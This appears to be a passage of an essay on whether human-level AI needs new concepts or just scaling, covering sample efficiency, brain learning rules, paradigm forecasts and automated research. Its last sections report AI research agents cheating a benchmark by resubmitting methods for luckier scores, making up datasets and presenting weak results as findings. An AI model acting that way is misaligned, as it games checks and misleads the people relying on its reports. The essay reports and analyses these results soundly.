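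This suggests the gap is real but doesn't identify the cause. Children's brains mature, and Frank relied on parents' reports of what their children say, so some of the acceleration may come from better speaking. He also suggests that children use the language they know to work out new words. Language models might acquire that ability through meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly and is a known idea.

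Size could explain part of the gap, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to show how little this helps. When a model divides its compute optimally, the penalty for limited size, A/N^α, equals β/α times the penalty for limited data, B/D^β. With the original exponents, β/α is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can reach the same loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as large. It therefore needs less data by a factor of

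1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. A 200,000-fold gap would shrink to about 24,000-fold.

But the formula describes ordinary training, and companies have had little reason to economize on text. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the developer Q Labs reports that its ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, matched a standard model trained on ten times as much text. The ensemble used 100 million tokens, roughly what a 12-year-old has heard. The choice of text matters too. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 124 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, including a small amount of text aimed at particular grammatical constructions. It scored 78.9% on one test, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on over 15 trillion tokens scored 49.6%, about what guessing would give. The small model's training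 text targeted the skill being tested, so the result shows that a large model can lack a particular skill, not that 100 million tokens are enough for everything.

Knoche thinks most of what remains comes from learning and planning inside a model of the world, which language-model training largely lacks. EfficientZero V2 (2024), which takes this approach, beat the human average on Atari after about two hours of play, as its predecessor had. But it did very badly at some games that need long exploration, scoring 100 in Private Eye against a human score of about 70,000. If Knoche is right, the missing concept is already known, since it is the idea behind Dyna, which Sutton published in 1990.

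The difference may instead lie in how the network is trained. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that brains resemble extremely large networks trained with very high learning rates. If this is right, it would be an empirical discovery about known methods.

Byrnes has a good answer to the complaint about unfair comparisons, which is that nobody can take a known general-purpose algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning continuously. But although nobody has run the experiment, he puts the chance at about 60% that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with two years of varied driving and a few ordinary additions, could drive as well as a person.

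### Would the brain's learning rule settle it?

The 2018 essay *Brains and backprop* proposed that one discovery in neuroscience could settle whether human-level AI needs a new concept. Its argument has four steps:

1. If backpropagation is the best way to train a large network and evolution could have produced it, the brain uses it.
2. The brain outperforms deep learning on many tasks, with less data and energy.
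3. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but the brain uses something else, a better algorithm probably exists, and AI needs a conceptual advance.
4. If the brain does use backpropagation, AI is mainly an engineering problem.

The first step requires knowing what evolution could have produced, which is much harder to establish than what brains do. The essay gives the example of wheels, which might work well on an animal but have no obvious evolutionary path. If backpropagation also lacked a path, its absence from the brain is not evidence about whether it is the best method.

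It is not known whether the brain learns by anything like backpropagation. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. The brain would need a second set of connections to do this, and neurons have no known way to keep the two sets matched so exactly. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that small networks could learn with fixed random weights on the return path. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported that this method and several other biologically motivated ones did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

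Researchers have since found signals in mice that a method like backpropagation would need. Valerio Francioni and colleagues (2023) trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of a few neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed with each neuron's role in the task. This suggests that the cortex can give individual neurons their own corrections, but learning rules other than backpropagation also need such corrections. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed one in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and then their connections change to match. In simulations it learned better than backpropagation under some conditions that animals face, such as having few examples.

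Even if neuroscientists found that the brain uses a different learning rule from deep learning, it wouldn't follow that stronger AI needs that rule. Neurons are slow and noisy and communicate mostly with their neighbours, and a rule suited to those constraints might have no advantage on a graphics processor. The brain could also outperform deep learning for other reasons, such as its size or its innate rewards.

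The fourth step is the weakest. Backpropagation determines how to change a network's weights, but not what the network should learn from or how to arrange its parts. LSTM, the transformer and diffusion models are all trained with backpropagation, but they also needed other ideas. A commenter similarly argued in 2018 that AI needed a breakthrough in how it represents knowledge, whatever learning rule the brain uses. Another said it mattered more whether the brain follows gradients at all, since backpropagation is only one way to compute them.

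### The case for known methods

Companies may not need models that learn from as few examples as people do. Patel himself notes that a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Reading every public program before writing one would be impractical for a person, but it can be worthwhile for a model that then works for millions of customers. Many office tasks are also common enough for companies to collect examples of them.

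Recent results also weaken the claim that language models can't cope with unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best language model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. The change in software added 37 points without any change in the model's weights.

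Astra has had a vast amount of training before it starts each game, so these scores don't show that it learns as efficiently as a person. They also don't show that known methods were enough, because OpenAI has not published a full account of how it trained Astra, and the gain could come partly from an idea that outsiders have never seen.

Secrecy affects most judgements about the leading companies. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, and Amodei describes "compute multipliers" without saying what they are. In 2025, Patel asked Sutskever what principle might make models generalize better, and Sutskever said he had opinions but could not discuss them freely. Counts based on published papers therefore tend to miss some recent ideas. Claims of progress are just as hard to check. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers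 several weeks, but its 81-page technical report doesn't mention this contribution.

Patel tries to infer what closed labs keep secret from how fast others catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way, so he concludes that data must be driving most of the progress. This inference is doubtful because a company could use a secret idea to train a model that reasons better, and competitors could then imitate its reasoning without learning the idea. Competitors may also find the same idea themselves, as DeepSeek did when it found a way to train reasoning models within months of o1.

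### How long a new paradigm would take

Some people think that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes this. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. Applied to the wait for a discovery, the rule gives

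P(more than r further years) = T/(T + r)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Alexander gives even odds that an equally important paradigm will arrive within the next nine. The same reasoning gives a 25% chance within a third of that time, or three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives even odds of an equally important advance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He thinks the wait will be shorter than these estimates, because the field has many more researchers and AI can help them.

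The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance like the transformer and more than 48 for the next one like deep learning. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. If AGI needs the brain's learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, the wait might have begun in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their mathematical model of the neuron. Starting there gives a 25% chance of success within about 28 years. The calculation also assumes that a single new paradigm will be enough.

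Alexander also expects little delay between a discovery and its use. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. The delay may be short for an idea that already works on a small scale. But spare computing power alone would not have supplied the missing details that held back diffusion models and fast weights.

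Alexander also argues that companies will have alternatives ready if language models stop improving, and will try them until one works. These companies have far more money and people than earlier researchers had. But research on neural networks stalled for over a decade after the limits of perceptrons became clear in the late 1960s, even though the mathematics of backpropagation already existed in other fields. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply a long wait, but it doesn't rule one out, and his formula allows for either a long wait or a short one.

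### What AI researchers can do

If AI systems could do research themselves, they might find any missing ideas. Two studies from 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on very different kinds of research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents got six days per question, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. They had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

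The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial hypotheses were close to those of the original researchers, but they tested them poorly. They used small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

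A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results point fairly precisely to a weakness in judging evidence and changing course.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattering the user, in a small language model without damaging its general abilities. In each run, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw their score and tried again. They could see one another's results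 and code.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of the gap on one and 90% on the other scores √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, and their top methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

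For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The human comparison is less impressive than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. The people's ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities on only four of the seven behaviours, which suggests that they needed adjustment more than replacement. The team also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts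 because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score.

### Does automation favour variations over concepts?

Automating research should speed up progress more if most progress comes from testing variations than if it depends on rare concepts. If testing variations takes 90% of researchers' time and AI agents make it ten times as fast, the work takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so progress is 5.3 times as fast. If testing variations takes only half of the time, progress is 1.8 times as fast.

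The two studies seem to support this, since agents did well when they could try many variations and badly on open-ended questions. The way they searched is also consistent with it. The range of methods that Chen's agents tried stayed flat or narrowed slightly while their scores rose. Prime Intellect asked agents to improve the optimizer for a small GPT model and found that one of them could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

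But the studies differ in more than the need for concepts:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Raise a set of scores | Answer a research question |
| Feedback | A benchmark score after each attempt | Comments from automated reviewers |
| Final judges | Benchmarks and automated audits | The original researchers |
| Human comparison | One untested idea, up to eight hours | A paper that took months |

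The agents in the second study had reasonable hypotheses, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain their failure. The lack of a reliable score may explain it better. Machines can also search for less familiar ideas when they have a score, as DiscoRL did when it found a new learning rule, but even a modest variation can be hard to judge without one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on tasks without a reliable score can contain systematic errors that neither agents nor people notice.

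The calculation also leaves out the time and computing power that tests require. Chen's agents could learn from a 30-minute run, but a full-size training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and faster agents do not shorten it. Smaller tests take less compute, but their results can mislead. New optimizers lost most of their advantage as models grew, while the transformer's lead over the LSTM increased with compute, so an agent that relied on small models would overrate the optimizers and underrate the transformer.

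New concepts may be harder than familiar ones for AI systems that do research, a problem that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models work well with the transformer because their training data includes a huge number of explanations of it and programs that use it. When an AI invents something as new as the transformer once was, no such material exists. Because models need so much data, they may be worse at developing the invention than they were at research on transformers. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, since AI could write its own training material or find a way to learn from less data. Learning from less data would also make later inventions much easier to master.

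A fairer test would give agents two sets of problems with equally good scoring and equally cheap experiments. Adjusting known methods would be enough to solve one set, while the other would contain problems that people had already found to require a new idea. Those ideas would have to be unpublished, because a model asked to improve on the networks of 2016 has already been trained on text about the transformer. Laboratories that don't publish their research could run this test on their own discoveries.
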